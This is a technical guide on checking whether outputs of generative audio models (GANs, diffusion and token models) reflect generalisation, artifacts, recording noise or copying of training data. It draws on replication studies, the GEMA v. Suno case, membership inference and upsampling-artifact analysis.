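# Checking generative models against their training data: how to tell generalisation from artifacts, noise and copying

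## Four explanations for an output that is not in the training data

A generative model is a computer program that produces speech, music, images or text resembling a collection of examples, called its training set. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its outputs resemble the examples. Anyone who has the program can then generate new outputs, or "sample" from it, usually by feeding in random numbers. Most outputs don't exactly match any training example. If a speech model produces a word that nobody recorded, it may have learned how the language builds words, or the word may be a by-product of the software, an effect of a bad microphone, or a training recording with a few details changed.

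### How the models produce an output

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an output, such as one second of sound. The discriminator scores both training examples and generated outputs as real or fake. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. The generator never receives the training examples directly, so it learns about them only through the discriminator's scores.

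A diffusion model generates output by removing noise. In training, developers add random noise of varying strength to each example and adjust a network, called the denoiser, to recover the clean version. Sampling starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser many times, at decreasing noise levels, until the output is clean. Many audio diffusion models do this on a compressed form of the sound, which a separate decoder then turns into a waveform.

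Token-predicting models generate sound much as language models generate text. A codec compresses the waveform into a sequence of discrete symbols called tokens. The model estimates the probability of each possible next token given the earlier ones, draws one, appends it and repeats. The codec's decoder then converts the finished sequence back into sound. In *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) sort most current music systems into token prediction and diffusion on compressed sound. A growing number are hybrids, in which a token model generates the outline of the piece and a diffusion model renders it as audio.

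### The four explanations

Novelty alone is easy to achieve. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a model that emitted pure noise would never copy anything, but it would be useless. They separate novelty, the absence of copying, from fidelity, the closeness of the outputs to the real data distribution, and reserve "generalisation" for the two together.

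Generalisation means producing new outputs that follow regularities of the source of the data and do not depend on which particular examples were in the training set. *Generative Adversarial Phonology* (Beguš, 2020) gives an example from speech. English speakers release [p], [t] and [k] with a puff of air at the start of "pit" but not after the [s] of "spit". Phoneticians measure the difference as voice onset time (VOT), the interval between the release of the consonant and the start of vocal-fold vibration. Beguš trained a GAN on raw recordings of both patterns. Its outputs had shorter VOTs after [s], as in English, and some combined sounds in ways that the training data never did. It would favour generalisation here if recordings the model never saw showed the same regularity, or if models trained on other examples from the same source produced the same kind of output. *Information-Theoretic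 Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) similarly describes memorising models as highly sensitive to the particular examples in training, and generalising models as much less so.

An artifact comes from the model's construction, the decoder or the measuring tool rather than the training data. For example, a decoder may leave a faint whistle at the same pitch in every clip. A less obvious example is an incorrect voice onset time (VOT) measurement, caused by software marking the start of vocal-fold vibration in the wrong place. Artifacts tend to remain when the training data changes and disappear when the decoder or measuring tool changes.

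The output may contain recording noise, which the model learned from the training data but which is not part of the speech. Suppose some speakers stood too close to the microphone, so that the puff of air after [p] left a low thump. A model trained on those recordings may produce thumps where no [p] occurs, and an analyst could mistake a thump for a consonant and the whole output for a new word. Evidence for this explanation would be that the same thump occurs in the training recordings, concentrated in particular sessions or microphones, and is absent from the outputs of a model trained on cleaned recordings.

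The last possibility is that the output only looks new and is in fact a near-copy, which reproduces a training example, or a distinctive part of one, with small changes. The sign of a near-copy is a training example that is much closer to the output than comparable recordings outside the training data are. In *Generation or Replication*, Bralios, Wichern and colleagues (2023) studied TANGO, a diffusion model that produces sound clips from text descriptions. When they trained it on 1,000 clips from AudioCaps, a collection of captioned sounds, over 90% of its outputs were almost identical to training clips. When they trained it on the whole collection, around 45,000 clips, they confirmed about 5 to 10 copies per 10,000. This second figure is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because they checked by hand only the pairs flagged by their automatic search.

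An output can also depend on particular training examples without being a recognisable near-copy of any of them, in which case it carries only a memorised trace. For example, a speech model might produce vowels like one particular speaker's without reproducing any clip of that speaker. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, describe a similar effect in image models, which they call "structural memorization". Their models removed noise from training images more accurately than from unseen ones, and the gap widened with longer training and larger models, whether or not any output was a copy. To find a trace in the outputs, an evaluator has to show that they change when particular examples are removed from the training set.

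The explanations can all hold for one model, and even for one output. Only a handful of the full TANGO model's outputs had a confirmed match in the training data. In the matched pairs, Bralios and colleagues noticed small differences, which they thought might come from the vocoder, the separately trained component that turns TANGO's output into a waveform. They also noticed extra sounds, possibly because TANGO's training procedure mixes pairs of clips. If they are right, a single clip can contain a near-copy, an artifact and a new combination of sounds.

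The explanation can also depend on how large a piece of the output one examines. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, found that some image models build new images as mosaics of small patches copied from different training images. A spoken sentence could likewise be new even if every syllable were copied from a recording. So it is better to explain a particular feature, such as a consonant or a sequence, than the output as a whole.

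Knowing what is in the training set is also little help in predicting whether a model will copy it. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) treats highly detailed prompts and repeated training content as the two main sources of copying in audio. Yet Bralios and colleagues found 257 duplicated clips in AudioCaps and no TANGO outputs that replicated them.

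### Why the training objective cannot settle the question

A diffusion model's close match to its training data does not show that it has learned the general pattern, so its outputs still need to be checked. The best possible solution to the training problem can be written down, and it copies the training data.

The training objective is the average squared error between the denoiser's guess and the clean example. Take a noisy input x, noise of standard deviation σ, and training examples y₁ to yₙ. Squared error is smallest when the guess equals the average of all the examples that could have produced x, weighted by how likely each is to have done so. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, derive the result:

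D(x; σ) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

wᵢ = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − yⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Each weight wᵢ depends on the distance between x and the example yᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. With a lot of noise, the weights are nearly equal and D is close to the average of the training set. With very little noise, almost all the weight falls on the nearest example.

If the training set consists of two numbers, −1 and +1, the formula simplifies to D(x; σ) = tanh(x/σ²), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. At x = 0.5 and σ = 2, the example at +1 gets a weight of 0.56 and D is 0.12, near the midpoint of the two examples. At the same x with σ = 0.5, the weight is 0.98 and D is 0.96.

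To sample, Karras and colleagues follow the equation dx/dt = (x − D(x; t))/t from high noise down to zero, with t as the noise level. In the simplest numerical scheme, halving the noise level moves the sample halfway from x to D, and the final step to zero noise moves it all the way. A sample that stands at 0.5 when the noise level is 2 then takes this path:

| Noise level t | Sample x | Denoiser's guess D(x; t) |
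|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.124 |
| 1 | 0.312 | 0.302 |
| 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.842 |
| 0.25 | 0.575 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 1.000 | |

The sample first drifts towards the middle, then turns and ends on the training example. This would also happen with finer steps. For any positive x the guess is positive, so the sample never crosses zero, and as the noise vanishes the guess tends to +1. A sample therefore ends at +1 if it starts positive and at −1 if it starts negative. Only a sample that starts at exactly 0 would stay there, and a random draw has zero probability of being exactly 0. Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, analysed the same two-point data with a different scaling of the noise and found the same turn. At a critical noise level the middle becomes unstable, and two stable paths lead from it to the data points.

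If −1 stood for a VOT of 20 milliseconds and +1 for one of 60, this sampler would produce only 20 and 60, never 40, although speakers often produce 40. With more examples or more dimensions, it would still only reproduce its training data. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) describes sampling with the optimal denoiser as essentially nearest-neighbour retrieval from the training data. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) concludes that an arbitrarily large model, optimised as well as possible, will regenerate its training set.

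The training objectives of the other model types do not prevent copying either. A discriminator cannot tell an exact copy of a training example from real data, so the GAN objective does not penalise copies. The objective only requires outputs to resemble the data, although Beguš writes that the discriminator also keeps them from replicating it. A token-predicting model reaches its lowest training loss when the probability it gives each continuation matches that continuation's frequency in the training set, and a model that did this perfectly would recite training sequences.

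Real diffusion models therefore generalise because they fall short of their optimum, as Kamb and Ganguli state explicitly. Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) add in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* that generative modelling has no "benign overfitting", in which a predictive model fits its training data perfectly and still does well on new data.

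An imperfect model does not necessarily generalise, though. Kaiser and Kollmann imitate such a model by blurring each training point into a bell curve. With a blur of 0.5 in the two-point example, the outputs scatter around 20 and 60 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 10. These values are new, but they count as generalisation only if real speakers vary in that way, which cannot be determined from the training objective.

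A low training loss does not prove that a model is copying either. In a simplified mathematical model of very wide networks, Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues found a long period of training in which the loss approaches zero but the outputs resemble neither the training examples nor the true distribution. These outputs are new, but they are closer to artifacts than to generalisation.

### Why real diffusion models fall short

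Marion and Wu sort the proposed reasons into three families: limited capacity, training dynamics and architecture.

The capacity explanation is that a network with too few parameters for its training set cannot store every example. The TANGO results are consistent with this, but they could also mean that the network trained on the full set had too little time to memorise each clip. Copying was nearly universal with 1,000 training clips and rare with 45,000, but Bralios and colleagues trained both versions for the same number of steps, so the small-set version was probably trained on each clip about 45 times as often.

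The training-dynamics account attributes new outputs to when training stops. A network learns broad regularities early and individual examples late, and developers usually stop in between. Marion and Wu trained image models on sets of 2,048 to 16,384 pictures and found that the time before memorisation began grew in proportion to the size of the set. Larger networks memorised sooner but also came closer to the real distribution beforehand, which capacity alone does not easily explain. Stopping early does not guarantee that a model avoids copying. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) observed samples moving closer to the training data while the loss on test data was still falling.

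The architectural explanation attributes new outputs to limits on what a network can compute. In a convolutional network, each output pixel depends only on a small neighbourhood of the input, and the same rule applies at every position. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best denoiser under those two limits and used it, with a single adjustable setting, to predict the individual images that trained networks produced. The median r² between predicted and actual images was about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For networks with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image, it was about 0.77 on one standard image set.

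*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) gives a threshold between memorisation and generalisation. Its theoretical model memorises when the restricted view available to each pixel carries more information about the training data than the logarithm of the number of examples, and generalises otherwise. The model agrees best with trained networks after 10 to 30 passes through the data. Agreement then slowly declines, so training dynamics may also affect the outputs later in training.

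As of 2026, researchers disagree about whether we understand why large diffusion models do not memorise their training data. Marion and Wu consider the question largely resolved, and their answer is that training stops long before memorisation would set in. Hunt and colleagues still call it "a fundamental mystery" how the models learn complex distributions from limited data instead of memorising the data. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Marion and Wu leave open what a network learns before it would start to copy.

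## Defining the claim and choosing the data and samples to compare

To find out whether an output is new, an evaluator has to compare outputs with the training data. The answer depends on how the evaluator defines the claim, what they count as training data, and how they draw the outputs, all of which they have to decide before measuring anything.

### What is supposed to be new

Almost every output has a new waveform, so this is little evidence of generalisation. A useful claim is about something more specific, such as a new melody, word, sequence of sounds or measured value.

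*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes copying a recording, where both the notes and the sound match, from copying a composition, where the notes match but the sound differs. The distinction mattered in *GEMA v. Suno*, a copyright case that the German music collecting society GEMA brought against Suno, a company whose model generates songs from text. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I, 2026) compared six well-known songs with six Suno outputs. The output for "Forever Young" was a new recording that doubled the beat and left out the closing trumpet solo, but its verse melody differed from the original by only one auxiliary note.

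The two sides also defined copying differently. Suno reserved "regurgitation" for exact copies of training data, and argued that GEMA had not shown any. GEMA also counted outputs that were similar enough. Both could be right about the same output, so it is better to choose the definition before looking at the results.

A good definition also excludes matches that are weak evidence of copying. Bralios and colleagues counted a sound as replicated only if it contained nearly identical complex patterns of frequency and time. This rules out steady noise and constant tones, which a model can easily reproduce without copying a recording.

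Speech recordings can contain the sounds of a word that nobody said. Suppose no speaker said "scan", but one said "this can". A search of the transcripts for "scan" would find nothing, although the recording contains nearly the same sounds in the same order. To check a claim that the model combined sounds in a new way, the evaluator has to search for the sequence of sounds, including across word boundaries.

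A model that has learned its source well will often produce values outside the training range. Suppose a model has learned the distribution of voice onset times perfectly, and an evaluator compares 1,000 of its outputs with 500 training values. If all 1,500 values are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the largest is an output with probability 1,000/1,500, or two thirds. An output above the training maximum therefore doesn't show that the model went beyond what speakers do, which would take a comparison with a much larger set of recordings.

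### Everything the model learned from

A model's training data often includes more than the dataset its developers name. TANGO trains only its denoiser on AudioCaps. Its text encoder, which turns captions into numbers, comes from a pretrained language model, and its vocoder was trained on other audio. A generated sound missing from AudioCaps could therefore still come from the vocoder's training data.

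Developers also alter the data during training. TANGO's training mixes clips in pairs, so the AudioCaps collection allows about a billion different mixtures, too many to list. An output with a dog barking over a siren may be a near-copy of one of these mixtures, even though no file contains both sounds. Searching for the bark and the siren separately is more practical.

Changing the speed of recordings has a similar effect on measured values. Slowing a recording to 90% of its speed lengthens a VOT of 60 milliseconds to about 67. If 60 was the longest VOT in the original recordings, an output of 65 would lie outside their range but inside the range of the training data.

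Developers can also train several parts of a model on the same collection. *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of the music generator AudioLDM2 trained its compression network on the Free Music Archive, a collection of over 106,000 tracks, and later used the same collection to tune the parts that generate sound. An evaluator who checked only the data for the last stage could miss the source of a match in another model built this way.

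Developers often use a validation set to decide when to stop training or which version of a model to release. The model never trains on those examples, but the choice of model depends on them, so a separate held-out set is safer for the final comparison.

### Duplicates within and between the sets

Duplicates encourage copying and also make matches harder to interpret. When Kim and colleagues audited a model that takes recordings as input, 31 of the 32 matches they confirmed involved a second copy of the input recording. Listeners therefore could not tell whether the model had followed its input or copied from memory. Developers can remove duplicates before training, but afterwards an evaluator can only label them, so that a match with any copy counts as a match with the whole group.

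Bralios and colleagues searched AudioCaps for duplicates by comparing every clip with every other. They reduced each clip to a descriptor of 1,712 numbers, a coarse picture of how the energy in 16 frequency bands changes over time. They then computed the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two descriptors have the same proportions. Some sounds resemble almost everything, so they corrected for this:

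corrected similarity = s(q, r) − 0.5 × b(q)

Here s(q, r) is the similarity between clips q and r, and b(q) is the average similarity between q and the five clips most like it in a background set of 1,000 clips from outside AudioCaps. The threshold for the corrected value was 0.5025. A pair with a similarity of 0.95 passes if b(q) is 0.80, because its corrected value is 0.55. If q is a common kind of sound and b(q) is 0.93, a pair with the same similarity has a corrected value of 0.485 and fails.

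The correction depends on which of the two clips is used as q, so they kept a pair only if it passed in both directions. They joined overlapping pairs into groups and examined each group by hand. They confirmed 88 of the 276 candidate groups as duplicates, containing 257 clips in total. The manual step was essential because it rejected more than two thirds of the candidate groups. Joining pairs can itself cause errors, because if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three land in one group even if A and C are quite different.

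The 257 clips make up about 0.6% of AudioCaps, and keeping one clip from each group would remove 169 of them. There may be more duplicates, since nobody examined pairs below the threshold. Some duplicates came from different YouTube videos that used the same intro sound, so comparing video titles or addresses would not have found them.

The evaluator should run the same search between the training set and the held-out set. If 50 of 1,000 held-out clips have a duplicate in the training set, the held-out set will have a 5% match rate, and a model that copies 4% of the time will look better than real new data.

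Removing too many clips from the held-out set can also bias the comparison. Real recordings from one source often resemble each other, so a held-out set without any clip that resembles the training data is not a fair sample of that source. Ordinary outputs would then look suspiciously close to the training set. The evaluator should therefore remove true duplicates but keep clips that are merely similar. For speech, where to draw this line depends on the claim. A claim that a model generalises to new speakers requires that no speaker appear in both sets, but a claim about new words may not.

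### How to draw the outputs

An evaluator who wants to know how often a model copies in ordinary use needs a random sample of ordinary requests and has to count every output. A test of whether the model can copy at all should use the conditions most likely to produce a copy, usually the training prompts. Held-out prompts show how the model handles requests it did not train on, but they represent ordinary use only if users write similar prompts. Some models, including many GANs, take no prompt, so the evaluator draws new random numbers as input instead.

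The optimal denoiser, which averages over all training examples when it has no prompt, shows why training prompts are so revealing. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, consider a model in which each training prompt belongs to a single example. For prompt i, the average then has only one member, with a weight of 1 at every noise level:

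D(x; σ, prompt i) = yᵢ

An optimal model would return the training example yᵢ whenever it received that example's prompt. The objective does not specify an output for prompts that never occurred in training.

Kim and Lee trained a model to enlarge tiny face photographs to 32 by 32 pixels. When the input was an 8 by 8 pixel version of a training photograph, the outputs they display copy that photograph. When it was an 8 by 8 version of a new photograph, the model produced new faces. An evaluator who tried only new inputs would have missed the copying. The new faces were also nearly identical to one another, so the model had not learned how much faces can vary for a given input. With inputs of only 2 by 2 pixels, the outputs varied for both training and new photographs. The copying in this experiment therefore depended on how much information the input carried.

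Bralios and colleagues sampled TANGO with its training captions, so the copying rate they found applies to those captions, not to ordinary use. New captions would probably give a lower rate, though the study did not test this. A very specific input can affect copying even more than the choice of random numbers. When Kim and colleagues regenerated one copied instrument part, the copy reappeared in all eight attempts with the original accompaniment as input and never without it.

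*GEMA v. Suno* turned on the same issue. GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno's model the original lyrics of each song, its title and a style such as "70s, Disco, Electronic, Soul, Funk", but no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered the same prompt many times for each song:

| Song | Identical prompts |
|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 |
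| "Forever Young" | 12 |
| "Rasputin" | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | 4 |

GEMA told the court that the other outputs also infringed copyright, and that it had submitted the most striking one for each song. Suno objected that 338 targeted attempts with complete lyrics were not normal use, and that the lyrics largely dictated the rhythm and the shape of the melody. In July 2026 LG München I ruled mostly for GEMA, finding that the model had memorised the songs and that the outputs reproduced them recognisably. According to Kim and colleagues, the judgment was not yet final in October 2026.

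The court reasoned correctly that repeating an unchanged prompt does not steer the model, because the probabilities of the possible outputs stay the same. But choosing the best output afterwards changes what that output can show. Suppose a prompt led to a recognisable copy only 1% of the time. With 176 independent attempts, the chance of at least one copy would be 1 − 0.99¹⁷⁶, or about 83%. With four attempts, it would be about 4%. The selected output for "Atemlos" is therefore compatible with a low rate of copying, while the one for "Mambo No. 5" suggests a higher rate. Estimating these rates would require judging all the outputs and calculating a confidence bound.

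None of this undermines the finding that the model could reproduce the songs, because one clear copy is enough to show that, however many attempts it took, provided that the prompt did not supply the melody. Suno and GEMA disagreed about whether it did, with GEMA maintaining that lyrics determine only which syllables are stressed. An evaluator could help settle this by entering the lyrics, title and style of comparable songs that were not in the training set, and measuring how close the outputs come to those songs' real melodies. This would give a baseline for how much of a tune the words alone determine.

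Suno also argued that its model was too small to store even 1% of its training data. If so, the model could have copied only a limited amount in total, but that could still include six famous songs.

### When the training set is unavailable

Nobody in the Munich case disputed that the songs were in the training set. Outsiders usually don't know what a model was trained on. They can search public collections for matches, but if they find none, the original may be somewhere else. For the held-out set, they can use recordings made after the model's release, which it cannot have learned from, though these may differ from older recordings in style or equipment. For a study of copying in general, it is easier to use a model with public training data. Bralios and colleagues chose TANGO partly because its code was available and AudioCaps was small enough to search.

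Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular clip was in the training set. It relies on models usually having a lower error on examples they trained on. In *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025), Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues tried several such tests on four models. They mainly measured how often a test ranks a random training clip above a random unseen one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The best test reached about 55% on AudioLDM2 and on the sound generator AudioGen, and 52% on FIGARO, which generates written music. It reached 71% on TANGO, which has a much smaller training set.

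Even for TANGO, this is weak evidence about any single clip. The best test caught 17% of training clips at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen clips. If 10 out of 1,000 suspected clips were in the training set, the test would flag about two of them, along with about ten that were not.

Dataset inference pools these weak signals over a whole collection, such as one label's catalogue. Proboszcz and colleagues gave each clip a score, then used a statistical test to check whether the suspected clips scored higher on average than an equal number of clips known to be unseen. If the average scores differ by d standard deviations and each set has n clips, the test statistic is roughly

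t ≈ d × √(n/2)

and it has to exceed about 2.3 for significance at the 1% level. A gap of 0.1 standard deviations needs about 1,100 clips in each set, while a gap of 0.8 needs fewer than 20. In the experiments, 20 clips were enough for TANGO, 300 for AudioLDM2 and FIGARO, and 900 for AudioGen. At ten seconds per clip, 900 clips are two and a half hours of sound, which a record company has but many individual musicians do not.

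A positive result is convincing only if the two sets would get similar scores from a model that had trained on neither. If a musician compares released songs with unreleased demos, the released songs may get better scores simply because they are more polished. A negative result is inconclusive because the collection may be too small to produce a detectable signal. The tests also require the model's internal errors or probabilities, which companies do not normally provide when they offer a model only through a website. A positive result shows that the model trained on the collection, but not that any particular output copies it.

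Liu and colleagues report much better results from outputs alone. They automatically wrote a caption for each candidate track, had the model generate music from it, and trained a classifier to decide from the two recordings whether the track had been in the model's training set. They trained the classifier on two music generators and tested it on a third, with accuracy of up to 98.6%. However, the tracks from the training set were real recordings, while the "unseen" tracks came from another AI music generator. Because the classifier received a descriptor of the candidate track itself, it could have succeeded just by telling real music from synthetic music.

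Two of their other results make this explanation more plausible. Their most accurate descriptor captures fine acoustic detail. When they asked a language model to rate how similar each track was to the matching output, training tracks averaged 7.44 out of 10 and the others 6.94, a small gap compared with the classifier's near-perfect accuracy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the signal may come from how they constructed the unseen tracks. On AudioLDM2, their best classifier was right 97.5% of the time, whereas Proboszcz and colleagues, who used real recordings for both groups, scored close to chance on single clips even with access to the model's internals. The two teams used different methods and data, but repeating the classifier experiment with real unseen recordings would show how much of its accuracy comes from detecting whether a track was in the training data.

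## Ruling out artifacts of the model and of the measurement

Audio artifacts can come from the network layers that lengthen the signal, the decoder that produces the final waveform, or the tool that measures the result. Evaluators should check all three before they search for copies, because artifacts distort the comparison with the training data. If a decoder adds a whistle to a copied recording, the copy may seem less similar to the original than it is.

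### How upsampling adds frequencies

Networks that generate waveforms usually start with a short sequence of numbers and lengthen it through a series of upsampling layers. *Adversarial Audio Synthesis* (Donahue, McAuley and Puckette, 2018) introduced WaveGAN, the network that Beguš later trained on English consonants. It generates about one second of sound at 16,000 samples per second, and each upsampling layer has a stride of four, meaning that it makes the sequence four times as long.

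A transposed convolution layer in WaveGAN inserts three zeros after every value, then slides a short filter of learned weights along the result to fill the gaps. Inserting the zeros creates oscillations that the input did not have. A constant signal 1, 1, 1 becomes 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, which repeats every four samples. At 16,000 samples per second, that is a tone at 4,000 Hz with an overtone at 8,000 Hz. Constant signals are common inside networks because many layers add a fixed offset to their output or cut off negative values.

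The second step can remove the tone, but only with particular weights. WaveGAN's filters each have 25 weights. If all of them were 1, the constant input would produce 7, 6, 6, 6, 7, 6, 6, 6, because 25 is not a multiple of 4 and every fourth sample includes one extra weight. With 24 equal weights, the output would be a steady 6. Learned weights are rarely equal, so some of the tone usually remains.

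Inserting zeros also copies everything else in the signal. If the input has a sampling rate of r, a component at frequency f reappears at r − f, r + f, 2r − f and so on. In WaveGAN's last layer, where r is 4,000 Hz, a component at 300 Hz reappears at 3,700, 4,300 and 7,700 Hz. English [s] has much of its energy in this range, so an analyst could mistake the copies of a vowel for a faint [s].

*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by researchers at the music-streaming company Deezer, gives a general formula for the tones. A layer with stride k and input rate r adds lines to the spectrum at 0, r, 2r and so on, up to half its output rate of kr. Each later layer copies the lines it receives. For a 16 kHz network with stride-4 layers, this predicts:

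| Layer | Sampling rate, in and out | Lines in the final sound |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 4,000 to 16,000 Hz | Multiples of 4,000 Hz |
| Second to last | 1,000 to 4,000 Hz | Multiples of 1,000 Hz |
| Third to last | 250 to 1,000 Hz | Multiples of 250 Hz |

The second-to-last layer produces lines only at 0, 1,000 and 2,000 Hz. The last layer then copies them to 3,000, 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 Hz. The lines from earlier layers are especially easy to misread in speech because 250 Hz is within the normal range of voice pitch.

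The functions between the layers add frequencies too. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis*, work through the example of ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A pure tone passing through it gains overtones at 2, 4, 6 and more times its frequency. Any overtone above half the sampling rate folds back into the audible range. At 16,000 samples per second, a tone at 2,700 Hz gains an overtone at 10,800 Hz, which ends up at 16,000 − 10,800 = 5,200 Hz. If the tone rises to 2,800 Hz, the artifact falls to 4,800 Hz.

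Tonal lines therefore stay at the same frequency whatever the model is producing, and show up as horizontal stripes in a spectrogram, a picture of frequency over time. Copied and folded components change frequency when the sound does, sometimes in the opposite direction, and are harder to tell from speech.

### Comparing seeds, checkpoints and architectures

An untrained network has learned nothing from data, so any pattern in its output comes from its construction. In *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* (2020), Pons, Pascual and colleagues fed white noise to untrained versions of MelGAN, a vocoder, and Demucs, which separates songs into instruments. Both produced horizontal lines in the spectrogram. The lines disappeared when the team replaced the upsampling in Demucs with a method that repeats each value instead of inserting zeros, but the new method weakened some high frequencies.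 *Upsampling layers for music source separation* (2021) calls this weakening a filtering artifact.

Training can teach a network to suppress the tones, but not reliably. Pons and colleagues trained large versions of Demucs with different upsampling methods and scored how cleanly they separated songs. The version with transposed convolutions scored 5.35 decibels, and the one that repeats values scored 5.17. But in informal listening, they noticed that tones could still emerge after training, especially in silent passages and with unfamiliar kinds of sound, and that the versions that lengthen the signal by repeating values or interpolating linearly between them avoided this. A good overall score therefore doesn't prove that the tones are gone.

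*dCoNNear* (2025) describes a more direct test, which feeds a pure 1,000 Hz tone into a network that imitates the inner ear. Every upsampling method tested produced extra peaks, and these persisted after training. The test works for any network that takes sound as input, including a codec, but not for a GAN that takes only random numbers.

The Deezer researchers tested whether the lines depend on the training data. They trained the DAC codec four times, twice on one music collection with different random seeds and once on each of two other collections. They passed music through each version, averaged the spectra over time to blur out the melodies, and subtracted the smooth background. All four versions had peaks at the same frequencies, with slightly different heights. The training data did affect one feature, a cutoff at 8 kHz in the version trained on recordings sampled at 16 kHz, which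 cannot contain higher frequencies.

*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) states that the architecture alone determines this fingerprint. The positions of the peaks fit that claim, but their heights varied between the four versions, and the Demucs results suggest that training affects how audible the peaks are.

Repeating an experiment with a new random seed therefore has limited value here. A feature that appears with only one seed is probably an accident of that training run. A feature that appears with every seed could come from the data or the architecture, and the evaluator has to change the architecture to find out which. For example, giving the last layer a stride of 5 instead of 4 should move its line from 4,000 to 3,200 Hz, while a real property of English speech should stay at the same frequency. Early checkpoints, versions of the model saved during training,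 also help, because a feature that is already present at the start was not learned.

The lines are also regular enough to identify generated music. A simple classifier that the Deezer team trained on them recognised over 99% of the outputs from most generators, but only 40% of the songs from Udio 32, a version of a commercial generator that was not in its training data. The team suspects that Udio changed its architecture between versions. An evaluator who looks only for the lines that a known architecture produces can miss the lines from a different one.

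*MUSEBENCH* (2026) reports that when the lines are too faint to see, applying a second Fourier transform to the spectrum makes them clearer. The second transform turns a row of evenly spaced lines into a single peak. The harmonics of a voice are evenly spaced too, so in speech the evaluator should also check whether the spacing stays fixed while the pitch changes.

### Passing real recordings through the decoder

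If a separate decoder produces the waveform, an evaluator can test that decoder without the generating network. The evaluator encodes and decodes real held-out recordings, then measures the originals, the resynthesised versions and the model's outputs in the same way, with matching sampling rates, file formats and clip lengths. *CodecFake+* (2025) similarly uses resynthesised real speech in place of generated speech to build detectors.

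Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unusual click after [p] appears in 6% of 1,000 outputs, 5% of 1,000 resynthesised recordings and none of the 1,000 originals. The decoder is then the likely source, since it produces the click even when the input is real speech, and with samples of this size the gap between 5% and zero is very unlikely to be chance. The gap between 6% and 5% could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +3 percentage points.

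Other results would point elsewhere (these numbers are also invented):

| Outputs | Resynthesised recordings | Originals | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5% | 0% | The decoder |
| 6% | 5% | 5% | The source itself, its recordings or the measuring tool |
| 6% | 0% | 0% | The generating network |

The last row does not fully rule out the decoder as the cause of the click. A generating network may produce token sequences that no real recording would yield, and the decoder may handle these badly. To test this, the evaluator can replace a few tokens in an encoded real recording with random ones and see whether the click appears.

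Decoders change real speech by amounts that matter for phonetics. Gu and colleagues passed recordings through several decoders and measured the change in pitch in cents (hundredths of a semitone). On speech from Common Voice, which volunteers recorded, the typical error was 80 cents for the vocoder HiFi-GAN and 33 for DAC. For a voice at 200 Hz, those errors are nearly 10 Hz and about 4 Hz. On recordings by voice actors, the errors were 47 and 24 cents. The control should therefore use recordings that resemble the training data, because clean studio speech may understate the decoder's error.

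A decoder can also preserve one feature and damage another. In *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), listeners could still recognise speakers and accents in resynthesised speech whose sound quality had dropped. An evaluator making a claim about voice onset time (VOT) has to run the control on VOT, because a good result for pitch or accent does not show that the decoder preserves VOT.

The same reasoning applies when researchers edit a sound. In *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) altered a speech model's internal representation of a consonant, for example to make it more voiced, and used a vocoder to turn the result back into sound. Comparing that sound with the original recording would have mixed the effect of the edit with that of the vocoder, so they varied the strength of the edit and checked whether acoustic measurements rose or fell with it. Since every version went through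 the same vocoder, a constant vocoder effect could not have produced the trend.

WaveGAN has no separate decoder and no encoder to accept a real recording, so this control is unavailable. Evaluators therefore have to rely more on changing the architecture. Donahue and colleagues, for example, trained a variant that repeated values instead of inserting zeros.

### Checking the measuring tool

Some features exist only in the measurement. Pons and colleagues found that a common spectrogram setting that pads the ends of a clip creates marks at the edges of the spectrogram. They turned the setting off to avoid confusing these marks with edge effects from the upsampling layers.

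Upsampling artifacts can also mislead a tool that works well on real speech. To pronounce [p], a speaker closes the lips, which leaves a short near-silence before the release, and tonal artifacts are most likely to appear in silence. If a network leaves a faint 250 Hz line there, a pitch tracker could report vocal-fold vibration before the release, and the VOT measurement would be badly wrong. A formant tracker, which looks for the resonances that distinguish vowels, might report a line at 1,000 or 2,000 Hz as a formant.

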